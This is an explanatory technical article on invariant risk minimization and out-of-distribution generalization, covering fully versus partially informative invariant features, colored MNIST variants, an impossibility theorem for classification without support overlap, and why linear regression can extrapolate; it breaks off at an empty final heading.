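# Fully and Partially Informative Invariant Features: A Limit on Invariance-Based Learning

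## Learning from several environments

Invariance-based learning is a family of machine-learning methods for training predictors that keep working when conditions change. The methods take data from several sources, such as different hospitals or cameras, and look for features of the input whose relation to the label is the same in every source. How well this works depends on whether those features carry all the information the input contains about the label (fully informative) or only some of it (partially informative). Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, drew this distinction to explain why invariant risk minimization, the best-known method of the family, succeeds on some problems and fails on others that look much the same.

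### Shape and background

The usual example is a classifier that tells cows from camels in photographs. In the training photographs, most of the cows stand on grass and most of the camels on sand. The classifier can therefore reach a low training error by using either the shape of the animal or the color of the ground, and nothing in ordinary training favors the shape. If it uses the color of the ground, it is likely to mistake a cow on a beach for a camel.

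The evidence behind the story comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* by Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), who ran photographs of cows through a commercial tagging service. It tagged a cow in a pasture with 99% confidence, missed the cows in one beach picture, and produced only the tag "mammal" for another. Their main experiment used camera traps, which are fixed cameras that fire when an animal passes. A network trained on images from ten locations in the American Southwest misclassified 19% of the animal images from those locations and 41% of the images from nine new ones. The mix of species was similar in both groups, so it probably does not explain the gap. Cropping the images to the animal lowered the error rates to 8% and 20%, which suggests that the background causes only part of the problem. Lighting and camera angle also change with the location. Later papers, including the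 one by Ahuja and colleagues, mistakenly credit this work with training a network to tell camels from cows.

Larger models and larger datasets have not solved the problem. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) shows that CLIP, a widely used model trained on images paired with text, recognizes a water ouzel by the water around it. The same paper also reports that most errors on a benchmark meant to expose reliance on backgrounds were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah, so errors on such a benchmark don't necessarily show that a model relies on backgrounds.

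### Environments and the worst case

An environment is one source or condition of data collection. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) gives distinct sites, experimental regimes and time periods as typical cases. In the camera-trap study, each location is an environment. Each environment $e$ has its own joint distribution of inputs $X^e$ and labels $Y^e$. The learner receives samples from a set of training environments, $\mathcal{E}_{tr}$, but its predictor must work in a larger set, $\mathcal{E}_{all}$, which includes both the training environments and unseen ones.

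The risk of a predictor $f$ in environment $e$ is its expected loss there:

$$R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(X^e), Y^e)\big].$$

For classification, the loss $\ell$ can count mistakes, so the risk is the error rate. For regression, where the label is a number, the usual loss is the squared difference between prediction and label. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), pools the data from all training environments and chooses the predictor with the lowest average loss. This is sound when future data come from the same distribution as the pool, but otherwise a low average loss on the pool guarantees little about the loss on future data.

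Work on invariance therefore sets a different goal, which it calls out-of-distribution (OOD) generalization:

$$\min_f \; \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{all}} R^e(f).$$

The goal is to find the predictor whose risk in its worst environment is as low as possible. This standard is strict because low risk in any number of environments can't make up for high risk in one.

No method can make progress on this goal without some restriction on $\mathcal{E}_{all}$. For any two-class classifier, one can construct an environment in which every label is the opposite of the classifier's prediction, so its error there is 100%.

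### Invariant and spurious features

Invariance-based methods restrict the unseen environments by assuming that part of the relation between input and label never changes. Invariant features are features $\Phi^*(X)$ of the input for which the expected label, $\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \Phi^*(X^e)]$, is the same function of the features in every environment of $\mathcal{E}_{all}$. They must also have some predictive value, because otherwise a constant would qualify. Some work, such as *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data*, requires the label's whole conditional distribution to stay the same, not only its mean.

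Spurious features correlate with the label in some environments, but their relation to it changes between environments. In the cow example, the animal's shape is the invariant feature and the color of the ground is the spurious one. The ground color may still predict the label very well on the training photographs.

To prove anything about these features one needs an account of where the data come from. The usual one is a structural equation model, a set of equations stating how each variable arises from its causes and from noise. For regression, Ahuja and colleagues take over this model from earlier work on invariant risk minimization:

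$$Y^e \leftarrow w^*_{inv} \cdot Z^e_{inv} + \epsilon^e, \qquad X^e \leftarrow S(Z^e_{inv}, Z^e_{spu}).$$

The first equation gives the label as a weighted sum of the invariant features $Z^e_{inv}$, using weights $w^*_{inv}$ that are the same in every environment, plus noise $\epsilon^e$ that has mean zero and is independent of those features. The second gives the input by mixing the invariant features with the spurious features $Z^e_{spu}$ through an invertible matrix $S$. The mixing reflects the fact that a learner receives shape and background together as pixels rather than as separate variables. Because $S$ is invertible, some linear map of the input recovers the invariant features exactly. The distributions of both groups of features may change arbitrarily between environments, and the noise distribution may change too, as long as its variance stays bounded.

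A predictor trained on pooled data from several environments can do badly in a new one if it relies on a spurious feature. Suppose there is one invariant feature, $Z_{inv}$, and one spurious feature. The label is $Y = Z_{inv} + \epsilon$, where the noise $\epsilon$ has variance 1, and the spurious feature is a copy of the label with further independent noise added. This added noise has variance 0.25 in one training environment and 1 in the other. Least-squares regression on equal amounts of data from both puts a weight of 0.38 on the invariant feature and 0.62 on the spurious one. Its average squared error on the training data is 0.38, compared with 1 for a predictor that uses the invariant feature alone. In an unseen environment where the added noise has variance 9, the pooled predictor's error rises to about 3.6, while the invariant predictor's error is still 1. The pooled predictor's error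 grows without limit as the variance of the added noise increases.

Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, prove that the invariant predictor is also the best possible one in the worst case for squared loss, under two further assumptions. The first is that the variance of the label given the invariant features is the same in every environment. The second is that $\mathcal{E}_{all}$ includes at least one environment in which the rest of the input adds no information about the label beyond the invariant features. No predictor beats the invariant one in that environment, and the invariant predictor has the same error in every other environment, so no other predictor can have a lower worst-case error. The result depends heavily on the second assumption. If the background is useful in every environment that will ever occur, ignoring it may be needlessly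 cautious.

### Support

Environments can differ in how often a value occurs, or in whether it occurs at all. The support of a variable is the set of values it can take with positive probability (or, for a continuous variable, positive density). Support overlap holds when every value that can occur in an unseen environment can also occur in at least one training environment, even if its probability differs.

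Suppose 90% of the cows in one training environment stand on grass and 10% on sand, the split in a second is 80 to 20, and the camels follow the reverse pattern. In an unseen environment, 10% of the cows stand on grass and 90% on sand, again with the camels reversed. A classifier that relies on the ground will do badly there. The support has not changed, though, because all four combinations of animal and ground appeared in training. If the unseen environment contains snow, which no training photograph shows, support overlap fails.

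Support overlap can also fail for two features together even when it holds for each one separately. If every training cow stands on grass and every training camel on sand, the training data contain both animals and both grounds but no cow on sand. An environment with such a cow then satisfies support overlap for the shape and for the ground, but not for the two together. Ahuja and colleagues state the condition separately for the invariant features, the spurious features and the pair, because their results for classification depend on which of these conditions hold.

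### Invariant risk minimization

In practice nobody tells the learner which features are invariant. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, tries to find them by comparing the training environments. It splits the predictor into two parts: a representation $\Phi$, which turns the input into features, and a predictor $w$, which turns those features into a prediction. Number the training environments from 1 to $n$, and write $w \circ \Phi$ for the whole predictor, $\Phi$ first and then $w$. IRM solves

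$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R^{i}(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{such that} \quad R^{i}(w \circ \Phi) \le R^{i}(v \circ \Phi) \;\text{ for every } i \text{ and every alternative } v.$$

The objective is the average risk over the training environments. The constraint requires $w$ to be the best predictor for the features $\Phi$ in each environment separately, so no other choice of $w$ would give a lower risk in any of them. Without the constraint, the problem is ERM with equal weight on each environment.

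In the regression example above, a representation that keeps both features violates the constraint because no single $w$ is best in both environments. The best weights on the invariant and spurious features are 0.2 and 0.8 in the environment with the cleaner copy, and 0.5 and 0.5 in the other. A representation that keeps only the invariant feature satisfies the constraint, since the best weight on it is 1 in each environment. IRM therefore has a training error of 1, compared with 0.38 for ERM, but its error stays at 1 when the copy degrades.

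As *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) points out, IRM relies on spurious correlations varying across the training environments. If the copying noise had variance 0.25 in both environments, the weights 0.2 and 0.8 would be best in both, and IRM would choose them just as ERM would, even with more data from the same two environments.

The constraint puts one optimization inside another, which makes it awkward for training a neural network. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore also gave a practical form, IRMv1, which replaces the constraint by a penalty:

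$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} \Big( R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi)\big\|^2 \Big).$$

Here $\Phi$ outputs the prediction, and $w$ is a dummy multiplier equal to 1. The gradient measures whether rescaling the prediction would lower the risk in environment $e$, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the gradient gets relative to average accuracy.

### From causal discovery to learned features

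The idea is older than IRM and comes from the statistics of cause and effect. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) starts from a known property of causal models. The distribution of a target variable, given all its direct causes, stays the same when an experimenter intervenes on any variable other than the target. This need not hold if one of the causes is left out.

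They turned the property into a search procedure that tests, for every subset of the candidate variables, whether the target's relation to that subset is the same in all environments. The procedure returns only the variables common to every subset that passes. If the tests have a false-rejection rate of at most $\alpha$, then with probability at least $1-\alpha$ every returned variable is a cause. However, the procedure may omit some causes. With a single environment, the empty subset passes, so the procedure returns no variables. Adding environments can only enlarge the set of causes that are identifiable in principle.

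Such a search needs a fairly small set of meaningful variables, because the number of subsets grows very fast with the number of variables. A photograph has no such set, since it has a great many pixels and no single pixel is a cause of the label "cow". IRM still compares environments, but it learns the features instead of selecting them from a list, and it replaces the statistical test with an objective that a network can train on. Both methods look for invariance. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) describes probability as a property of a single distribution and invariance as a property across distributions, so pooling the data, as ERM does, discards the evidence of invariance.

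Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images with added color. The color correlates with the label in training, and the correlation reverses in the test. IRM did much better than ERM. In the 2020 paper, Ahuja and colleagues built another version, in which the correlation is just as strong in training and reverses just as sharply in the test. IRM did no better than ERM on this version. The two versions differ in how the labels are generated.

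## What it means for invariant features to be fully or partially informative

In both versions of colored MNIST, the shape of the digit is the invariant feature and the color is the spurious one. In the original version, color helps predict the label even when the digit is known, but in the other version it doesn't. In 2021, Ahuja and colleagues generalized this distinction and used it to classify the field's usual test problems.

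### The definition

The invariant features $\Phi^*(X)$ are fully informative if

$$Y^e \perp X^e \mid \Phi^*(X^e) \quad \text{for every } e \in \mathcal{E}_{all},$$

where $\perp$ stands for independence. For anyone who knows the invariant features, the rest of the input then changes nothing about the probability of any label. The features are partially informative if this condition fails in at least one environment. Later work has kept the distinction. *Feature Matching Intervention* (2025) repeats the definition unchanged, and *Learning Optimal Features via Partial Invariance* (2023) calls the condition sufficiency.

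The definition covers unseen environments as well as training ones. The features are therefore partially informative if the background helps in even one environment, and no amount of training data can prove that they are fully informative.

Invariant features can be fully informative without determining the label. Suppose the shape of the animal in a photograph fixes the correct label, and a clerk then flips one label in ten at random. The shape is still fully informative, because nothing in the photograph shows which labels were flipped, and so the background adds no information about the label once the shape is known. Now suppose an editor replaces the backgrounds to match the recorded labels, including the wrong ones. A cow on sand is now more likely than other cows to be labeled "camel", so the shape is only partially informative. The amount of noise is the same in both cases, but in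 the second the background helps predict which labels are wrong. If there is no noise, so that the invariant features determine the label, they are always fully informative, because the background has nothing to add.

In the partially informative case, a model that uses only invariant features should do worse in an environment where sufficiency fails than a model that also uses the other features, as *Learning Optimal Features via Partial Invariance* points out. This is compatible with the worst-case result in the previous section, because the same set of environments can include some where the background helps and one where it does not.

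### The same distinction as a quantity

Conditional mutual information measures how much the rest of the input adds:

$$I\big(Y^e; X^e \mid \Phi^*(X^e)\big) = H\big(Y^e \mid \Phi^*(X^e)\big) - H\big(Y^e \mid X^e\big).$$

Here $H$ is entropy, the average uncertainty about the label, measured in bits (a fair coin has an entropy of one bit). The first term is the uncertainty that remains after seeing the invariant features, and the second is the uncertainty that remains after seeing the whole input. The difference is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the independence condition holds in environment $e$. The features are fully informative if the difference is zero in every environment and partially informative if it is positive in at least one.

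The conditional mutual information is also exactly the gap in expected logarithmic loss between the best predictor that uses only the invariant features and the best predictor that uses everything. Most classifiers train on this loss, which penalizes a model more when it gives the correct label less probability.

The regression example in the previous section, where the spurious feature is a noisy copy of the label, is a partially informative case. If all the noise is Gaussian and the copying noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the quantity equals $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1 + 1/\sigma^2)$. This is 1.16 bits in the training environment with the cleaner copy, 0.5 bits in the other training environment, and 0.08 bits in the unseen environment, where the variance is 9.

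### Two models of classification

For tasks with two classes, Ahuja and colleagues use a pair of models that share their equations:

$$Y^e \leftarrow \mathsf{I}\big(w^*_{inv} \cdot Z^e_{inv}\big) \oplus N^e, \qquad X^e \leftarrow S(Z^e_{inv}, Z^e_{spu}).$$

The function $\mathsf{I}$ returns 1 if the weighted sum of the invariant features is zero or more, and 0 otherwise. The noise $N^e$ equals 1 with probability $q$, which is below one half and the same in every environment. The symbol $\oplus$ means that the label flips whenever $N^e$ is 1. The second equation mixes the features into the input, as in the regression model.

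The two models differ in a single assumption about the noise:

- Fully informative: $N^e \perp (Z^e_{inv}, Z^e_{spu})$. The noise is independent of all the features.
- Partially informative: $N^e \perp Z^e_{inv}$. The noise is independent of the invariant features but may depend on the spurious ones.

The weaker assumption allows a dependence on the spurious features but does not require it. The invariant features are therefore partially informative only if that dependence occurs in some environment.

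Causal graphs, in which arrows run from causes to effects, show where such a dependence might come from. In the fully informative graph, an arrow runs from the invariant features to the label, and arrows run from both the invariant and the spurious features to the input. The two groups of features are also linked, for instance because farmers keep cows on grass. No arrow connects the spurious features to the label, so every path from the ground to the label passes through the animal.

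The partially informative graph adds a path between the label and the spurious feature that bypasses the invariant features. In the anti-causal case, this path is an arrow from the label to the spurious feature, as when the spurious feature is a copy of the label. The path may also start from a hidden common cause, or confounder, that affects both the label noise and the spurious feature. In another graph in the 2021 paper, the label causes both the invariant and the spurious features, so an invariant feature does not have to be a cause of the label.

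*Diagnosing and Rectifying Fake OOD Invariance* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) adds the environment to the graphs as a variable, which shows another difference between them. In both graphs, the label is independent of the environment given the invariant features. In the fully informative graph, this remains true when the spurious features are also given. In the partially informative graph, it does not, because the spurious features are a common effect of the label and the environment. A learner that checks only for invariance therefore has a reason to reject the spurious features in the partially informative case but not in the fully informative one.

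Chen and colleagues leave the noise out of their equations for simplicity. Taken literally, the equations would make both of their models fully informative, because a label without noise is a function of the invariant features regardless of the other arrows. The arrow from the label to the background matters only if the label contains information that the invariant features do not.

### The original colored MNIST

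Arjovsky and colleagues describe the construction in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). Each image gets a preliminary label, which is 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9. The final label is the preliminary label, flipped with probability 25%. The image is colored red if its final label is 1 and green if it is 0, but the colors are swapped with probability $p^e$. The value of $p^e$ is 20% in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment.

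To find out how much the color adds, start from the fact that the colored image holds exactly the same information as the pair of digit figure and color, as *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem?* (2020) notes. For someone who knows the digit, then, only the color $C^e$ can add anything:

$$I(Y^e; X^e \mid \text{digit}) = I(Y^e; C^e \mid \text{digit}) = H(C^e \mid \text{digit}) - H(C^e \mid Y^e, \text{digit}).$$

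The last step uses the symmetry of mutual information to work with the uncertainty about the color instead of the label. Here $h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $p$. Given the final label, the only uncertainty about the color comes from the copying error, so the second term is $h(p^e)$.

For the first term, take an image of a 2. Its preliminary label is 0, and its final label is 1 with probability 25%. It is red if the final label is 1 and the copy is right, or if the final label is 0 and the copy is wrong. The probability of red is therefore

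$$0.25\,(1-p^e) + 0.75\,p^e = 0.25 + 0.5\,p^e.$$

For the digits 5 to 9, green has this probability, so the entropy is the same and the balance between the classes doesn't matter. The result is

$$I(Y^e; X^e \mid \text{digit}) = h(0.25 + 0.5\,p^e) - h(p^e).$$

| Environment | Copying error | Probability that a 2 is red | Entropy of the color given the digit | Entropy of the color given digit and label | Information added by the color |
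|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First training | 20% | 35% | 0.93 bits | 0.72 bits | 0.21 bits |
| Second training | 10% | 30% | 0.88 bits | 0.47 bits | 0.41 bits |
| Test | 90% | 70% | 0.88 bits | 0.47 bits | 0.41 bits |

The digit alone leaves $h(0.25) = 0.81$ bits of uncertainty about the label. Knowing the color removes about a quarter of this uncertainty in the first training environment and half in the second. The color is as informative in the test environment as in the second training environment, but its correlation with the label is reversed. For example, a red 2 has the final label 1 with probability 57% in the first training environment, 75% in the second and 4% in the test environment. Conditional mutual information measures how much information the color adds about the label but not the direction of the correlation, so it is not enough to determine whether using the color is safe.

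The example also shows why the noise must be independent of both groups of features jointly. The random flip is independent of the digit and, if the two classes are equally common, of the color, but it is not independent of the two together. In the second training environment, a red 2 has a flipped label with probability 75% and a green 2 with probability 4%.

Some information is too weak to change any decision. If the copying error were 30%, the color would add 0.09 bits, but the most probable label for a red 2 would still be 0. A classifier that used the color would make as many mistakes as one that ignored it, although its confidence estimates could be more accurate. The invariant features would still count as partially informative.

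The calculation does not depend on shape being the natural feature to use. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) treats the dataset as an abstract problem with two bits of input and also builds a flipped version in which the color is invariant and the digit is spurious. In the abstract, the two problems are identical except that digit and color swap roles, so the amounts of information are the same. A neural network may still behave differently on them because it processes shape and color differently.

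### The covariate-shift version

In the version that Ahuja and colleagues built in 2020, the final label is the preliminary one, with no flips. They draw a color at random for each image. In the first training environment, they keep the image-color pair with probability 90% if the color matches the label and 10% if it doesn't. These probabilities are 80% and 20% in the second training environment, and 10% and 90% in the test environment. The version is named after covariate shift, a change in the distribution of the inputs that leaves the relation between the whole input and the label unchanged.

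In the three environments, 90%, 80% and 10% of the images with label 1 have the matching color, as in the paper's copy of the original dataset. If the classes are equally common, color alone gives 0.53 bits of information about the label at a 90% match and 0.28 bits at 80% in either dataset. In the covariate-shift version, however, color adds no information once the digit is known, because the digit determines the label.

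Another way to reach zero, besides removing the label noise, is to keep the 25% flips but base the color on the preliminary label instead of the final one. No predictor could then be right more than 75% of the time, but the digit would be fully informative because the color would carry no information about the flips.

The 2020 paper also has a confounded version, in which the color copies the random flip rather than the label. When the classes are equally common, the color alone gives no information about the label. But once the digit is known, the flip determines the label, so the color adds 0.41 and 0.21 bits in the two training environments, the same as in the anti-causal version with the same error rates. Checking the correlation between color and label would not detect this dependence.

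For the 2021 paper, Ahuja and colleagues rebuilt the covariate-shift dataset with ten classes, one for each digit, and assigned each digit its own color. In the first training environment, every image has its digit's assigned color. In the second, 90% of images have the assigned color and the rest have a random one. In the test environment, all colors are random. Color and digit each fully determine the label in the first training environment, so data from that environment alone give no reason to prefer one over the other.

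### Sorting the test problems

The 2021 paper sorts the following problems into the two cases. The first three come from the linear unit tests, a set of small synthetic problems that a linear model can solve.

| Problem | Relation between label and features | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Unit test 1 (regression) | The spurious features are noisy effects of the label | Partially informative |
| Unit test 2 (cows and camels) | The animal features determine the label; the background matches the animal 95% to 99% of the time in three training environments | Fully informative |
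| Unit test 3 (classification) | The label generates both groups of features; only the invariant ones have the same averages everywhere | Partially informative |
| Original colored MNIST | The color copies a noisy label | Partially informative |
| Covariate-shift colored MNIST | The digit determines the label | Fully informative |
| Terra Incognita (camera traps) | People labeled the animals | Fully informative, by assumption |
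| COCO with colored backgrounds | People labeled the objects; each class has a majority background color | Fully informative, by assumption |

Each unit test also has a scrambled variant, which applies a random rotation to the features. The rotation is invertible and loses no information, so the variant belongs to the same case as the plain version.

For the synthetic problems, the equations determine whether the invariant features are fully or partially informative. The COCO dataset is less clear-cut. Its makers chose the background color according to the class of the object, with probability 80% for the majority color in training, so an arrow runs from the label to the spurious feature, as in the anti-causal graph. The dataset is fully informative only if the object in the picture completely determines the label. If some labels are wrong, or some objects are impossible to recognize, the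 color provides information about the label that the object does not. The same is true in principle of the ten-class colored MNIST, but the effect can only be small, since a network trained on digits with uninformative colors gets 99% of the test labels right.

### Photographs with human labels

Nobody knows the equations that generate real data, but Ahuja and colleagues argue that the invariant features are fully informative in most human-labeled datasets, because people label an image by the object in it, regardless of the background. They acknowledge that labelers may rely on the background when the object is blurred, which would make the data resemble the partially informative case, but they consider this rare.

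A dialogue at the end of *Invariant Risk Minimization* contains a related argument. One of its two fictional students says that predicting annotations means imitating how people turn pixels into labels, and that projects often employ several annotators per image to make this process nearly deterministic. The other student replies that some labels do not come from the image, as when the input is an X-ray and the label is the result of a biopsy on the same patient. The visible shape of a tumor would probably not fully determine the biopsy result, so other parts of the image might help to predict it.

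Chen and colleagues take the opposite view of ordinary photographs. They say that little work addresses the fully informative case because spurious correlations mostly occur in the partially informative one, and they give image backgrounds as an example. Neither they nor Ahuja and colleagues support their claims with measurements. The argument from human labeling seems stronger for clear pictures of familiar objects, since it at least describes how the labels came about, but it remains an assumption. Ahuja and colleagues state it as one when they place Terra Incognita and COCO in the fully informative case, and they write that we do not know which case applies in real data. Terra Incognita probably also contains exceptions, because some of the animals in such pictures are far away, half hidden or in the dark.

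One could try to measure the quantity by training one model on the invariant features and another on the whole input, then comparing their log losses in each environment. If the second model did clearly better, that would show that the features are partially informative. But this requires already knowing the invariant features, and finding them is the goal of invariance-based learning. If the two models did equally well, that would not show whether they would also do so in unseen environments.

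Whether the invariant features are fully or partially informative also depends on what the input contains. Cropping every photograph to the animal removes any information the background could add. Including the time and place of the photograph may help to identify an animal whose shape is ambiguous. Resolution matters too, because labelers may have worked from large, sharp originals while the network receives small copies that preserve less of the shape. Suppose two animals are equally common, the shape is unreadable in 10% of the copies, and the background matches the animal 90% of the time. The background then adds 0.53 bits for the unreadable images and nothing for the others, or 0.05 bits on average. Even this small amount makes the features partially informative, whether or not the labelers looked at anything besides the animal.

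## A limit common to both cases: new values of the invariant features

If an unseen environment can contain new values of the invariant features, the training data may not determine the correct labels for those values. This limit applies to classification whether the invariant features are fully or partially informative, even if the learner knows which features are invariant and ignores all the others.

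### The impossibility theorem

Ahuja and colleagues prove the result for the two-class model from the previous section, where the label before noise depends on which side of the hyperplane $w^*_{inv} \cdot z = 0$ the invariant features $z$ lie on. This hyperplane is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. The lowest error any classifier can achieve in every environment is the flip probability $q$.

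Write $\mathcal{Z}_{tr}$ for the set of values that the invariant features can take in the training environments. The theorem assumes that this set is bounded and that the hyperplane separates the two classes with a margin:

$$\min_{z \in \mathcal{Z}_{tr}} |w^*_{inv} \cdot z| > 0.$$

There must also be at least two invariant features, and their distribution may change arbitrarily in unseen environments. Under these conditions, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee an error of $q$ in every environment. (An algorithm is deterministic if it always returns the same classifier for the same data.)

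A margin usually makes classes easier to learn, but here it leaves a gap in which the hyperplane can move without changing the label of any training example.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose there are two invariant features and no noise, and the true weights are $(0.8, 0.6)$. The invariant features take only four values in training. The table compares the true hyperplane with one tilted by about 16 degrees, whose weights are $(0.6, 0.8)$. A positive score means label 1 and a negative score label 0.

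| Value of the invariant features | Where it occurs | Score, true hyperplane | Score, tilted hyperplane |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | Training | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| (1, 2) | Training | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| (−1, −2) | Training | −2.0 | −2.2 |
| (−2, −1) | Training | −2.2 | −2.0 |
| (1, −1) | Unseen environment | 0.2 | −0.2 |

The two hyperplanes agree on all the training values but disagree at (1, −1). If the learner picks the tilted hyperplane and the unseen environment contains only this value, its error there is 100%. If the tilted hyperplane had been the true one, picking the other would have given the same error. More data or more environments with the same four values would not help. The weights can point in any direction within an arc of about 143 degrees and still fit every training label.

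The new value is closer to the origin than any training value, and both 1 and −1 occur in training for each feature, although not in this combination. Support overlap must therefore hold for the invariant features jointly. The hyperplanes also give different predictions at (0.4, −0.4), even though this point lies inside the rectangle formed by the four training values.

### The proof

The first step shows that only the true labeling rule achieves an error of $q$ in every environment. Suppose a classifier disagrees with the true rule at some point. In an environment that contains only this point, the classifier is wrong whenever the noise does not flip the label, so its error is $1-q$, which is more than $q$ because $q$ is below one half.

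The second step constructs other hyperplanes that fit the training data. Let $c$ be the margin and let $r$ be an upper bound on the length of the training values. Add to the true weights a vector $\gamma$ that points in a different direction and has length at most $c/(2r)$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this changes the score of any training value by at most

$$|\gamma \cdot z| \le \|\gamma\| \, \|z\| \le \frac{c}{2r} \cdot r = \frac{c}{2}.$$

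Every score was at least $c$ away from zero, so each is still at least $c/2$ away, and no label changes. In the example, $c$ is 2 and $r$ is about 2.24, so any $\gamma$ of length up to 0.45 works. The tilted hyperplane in the table has a $\gamma$ of length 0.28. Shrinking $\gamma$ by any factor gives another hyperplane that works, so there are infinitely many.

This step needs at least two dimensions because a single feature leaves no other direction to tilt. It also needs bounded values, since even a tiny tilt might change the labels of some training values if they could lie arbitrarily far out along the hyperplane. Econometricians met the same problem earlier. According to *Finite Sample Inference for the Maximum Score Estimand* (2019), Charles Manski's 1985 proof that the weights in a similar model are identifiable required a variable with large support.

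Next, any two of these hyperplanes give some point opposite labels. If their weights $w$ and $w'$ point in different directions, the equations $w \cdot z = 1$ and $w' \cdot z = -1$ have a common solution, which is such a point. In the example, it is (5, −5).

Each of these hyperplanes would have produced the same training data if it had been the true one. A deterministic algorithm therefore returns the same classifier whichever hyperplane is true, so it can be right for at most one of them. Choosing at random doesn't help, because there are too many candidates for each to have a positive chance of selection. An algorithm may still return the true hyperplane by luck, but it can't guarantee this.

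Ahuja and colleagues also extend the argument to continuous features, where the unseen environment can occupy a small ball around a point of disagreement instead of the point itself. They extend it to more than two classes as well, if there is a margin between neighboring classes.

All the hyperplanes in the proof give zero weight to the spurious features, so selecting the right features does not remove the ambiguity. The invariance constraint does not remove it either. As stated in *DivIL* (2025), the constraint compares environments only at feature values that occur in all of them, so it does not restrict predictions for values that occur in none.

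### Why the result covers the partially informative case

In the partially informative model, the noise may depend on the spurious features, but constructing the tilted hyperplanes requires only the margin and the bounded range of the invariant features. Two hyperplanes that agree on every training value of these features still produce the same training labels when the noise is the same.

As in the earlier result for squared loss, the set of all environments includes one in which the spurious features add nothing, so the lowest worst-case error is still $q$. The true rule has this error in every environment. A classifier that disagrees with this rule at some point has an error of $1-q$ in an environment that contains only that point, because the features never vary there and so can't help predict the noise.

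### Why linear regression escapes

Now suppose that the labels in the example are real numbers, equal to the score plus noise with mean zero. With enough data, the average label approaches 2.2 at (2, 1) and 2.0 at (1, 2). The weights $a$ and $b$ must then satisfy

$$2a + b = 2.2, \qquad a + 2b = 2.0.$$

The only solution is $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.6$, which gives the correct prediction of 0.2 at (1, −1), a feature value that never occurred in training. In classification, the same two observations give only the inequalities $2a + b > 0$ and $a + 2b > 0$, which have infinitely many solutions.

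The example assumes that the learner already has the invariant features. When these are mixed with spurious features, IRM needs enough environments that differ sufficiently to find the weights, but it still does not need support overlap. Ahuja and colleagues show that the condition on the environments involves only averages of products of features and noise, and that features with a bounded range can satisfy it.

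Classification could avoid this limit in the same way if the label noise depended on the distance from the hyperplane. In the model above, the flip probability is the same everywhere, so the label frequencies give no information about distance. In logistic regression, the probability of label 1 is $1/(1 + e^{-w \cdot z})$. With the true weights, this is 90% at (2, 1) and 88% at (1, 2), and with the tilted weights the numbers are reversed, so a learner with enough data could tell the hyperplanes apart. *Identification of semiparametric discrete outcome models with bounded covariates* (2018) gives more general results of this kind. For example, assuming that one random coefficient has a normal distribution can fully make up for the limited range of the observed variables.

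Horowitz and Lee (2025) note in *Binary Classification with the Maximum Score Model and Linear Programming* that methods such as logistic regression can extrapolate but rely on restrictive distributional assumptions. If the real probabilities do not follow the assumed curve, the extrapolation may be wrong. Extrapolating this way is also probably least useful for clear photographs with human labels, since nearly everyone gives the same label and the label frequencies are close to 0% or 100%.

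Linear regression depends on an assumption too, namely that the relation is linear. *From inverse problems to neural operators* (2026) gives the example of fitting a straight line to data from a quadratic function, where the best line is unique but does not generalize. If the function is $x^2$ and the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best line predicts about 9.8 at $x = 10$, where the true value is 100.

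With more flexible models, regression has the same problem as classification. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) compares the sine function with a degree-nine polynomial that approximates it. The two differ by less than 0.01 between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, but at $2\pi$ the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 11.9. It also notes that, for any finite training window and any tolerance, infinitely many processes agree to within that tolerance inside the window and differ arbitrarily outside it.

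### How demanding support overlap is

Ahuja and colleagues respond to the theorem by assuming support overlap for the invariant features in all their positive results for classification. The following sections make the same assumption except where noted. Under support overlap, all the candidate hyperplanes give the right answer on every value of the invariant features that can occur, so the learner can use any of them without knowing which is the true one. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) also assumes support overlap and cites the theorem as a reason. New values of the spurious features can still cause failures.

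Colored MNIST satisfies the assumption by construction, since all its environments use digits from the same collection. The assumption is much less certain for photographs. A camera trap at a new location may photograph a coyote from an angle that never occurs at the training locations. If the invariant features describe the visible shape in detail, the coyote's shape from that angle is a new value of those features.

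In text, the assumption can fail for every test example. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) mentions models that learn five-digit addition perfectly but often fail on six-digit numbers. The digits and the rule are the same, but no six-digit number can occur in the training data.

Support overlap also depends on how one describes the input. In the sine example, replacing $x$ by the pair $(\sin x, \cos x)$ maps every input to a point on a circle, and the training window already covers the whole circle. Similarly, a camel seen from a new angle may have a new outline but still have a hump. Coarse features like this make overlap more plausible, but a network then has to recognize the hump in an image unlike those in training. The theory avoids this difficulty by assuming that a linear map recovers the invariant features in every environment.

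The theorem is also strict because the worst case includes environments made up entirely of values on which the candidates disagree. Suppose instead that a share $\delta$ of an environment consists of new values, and that a classifier agrees with the true rule on all the others. Its error is then at most

$$(1-\delta)\,q + \delta\,(1-q) = q + \delta\,(1-2q).$$

With 10% label noise and 5% new values, the error is at most 14%. *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* (2025) likewise predicts that performance will worsen in proportion to the share of unfamiliar inputs. A few new values may therefore do little harm on average, although the worst-case guarantee no longer holds.

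### Weaker conditions

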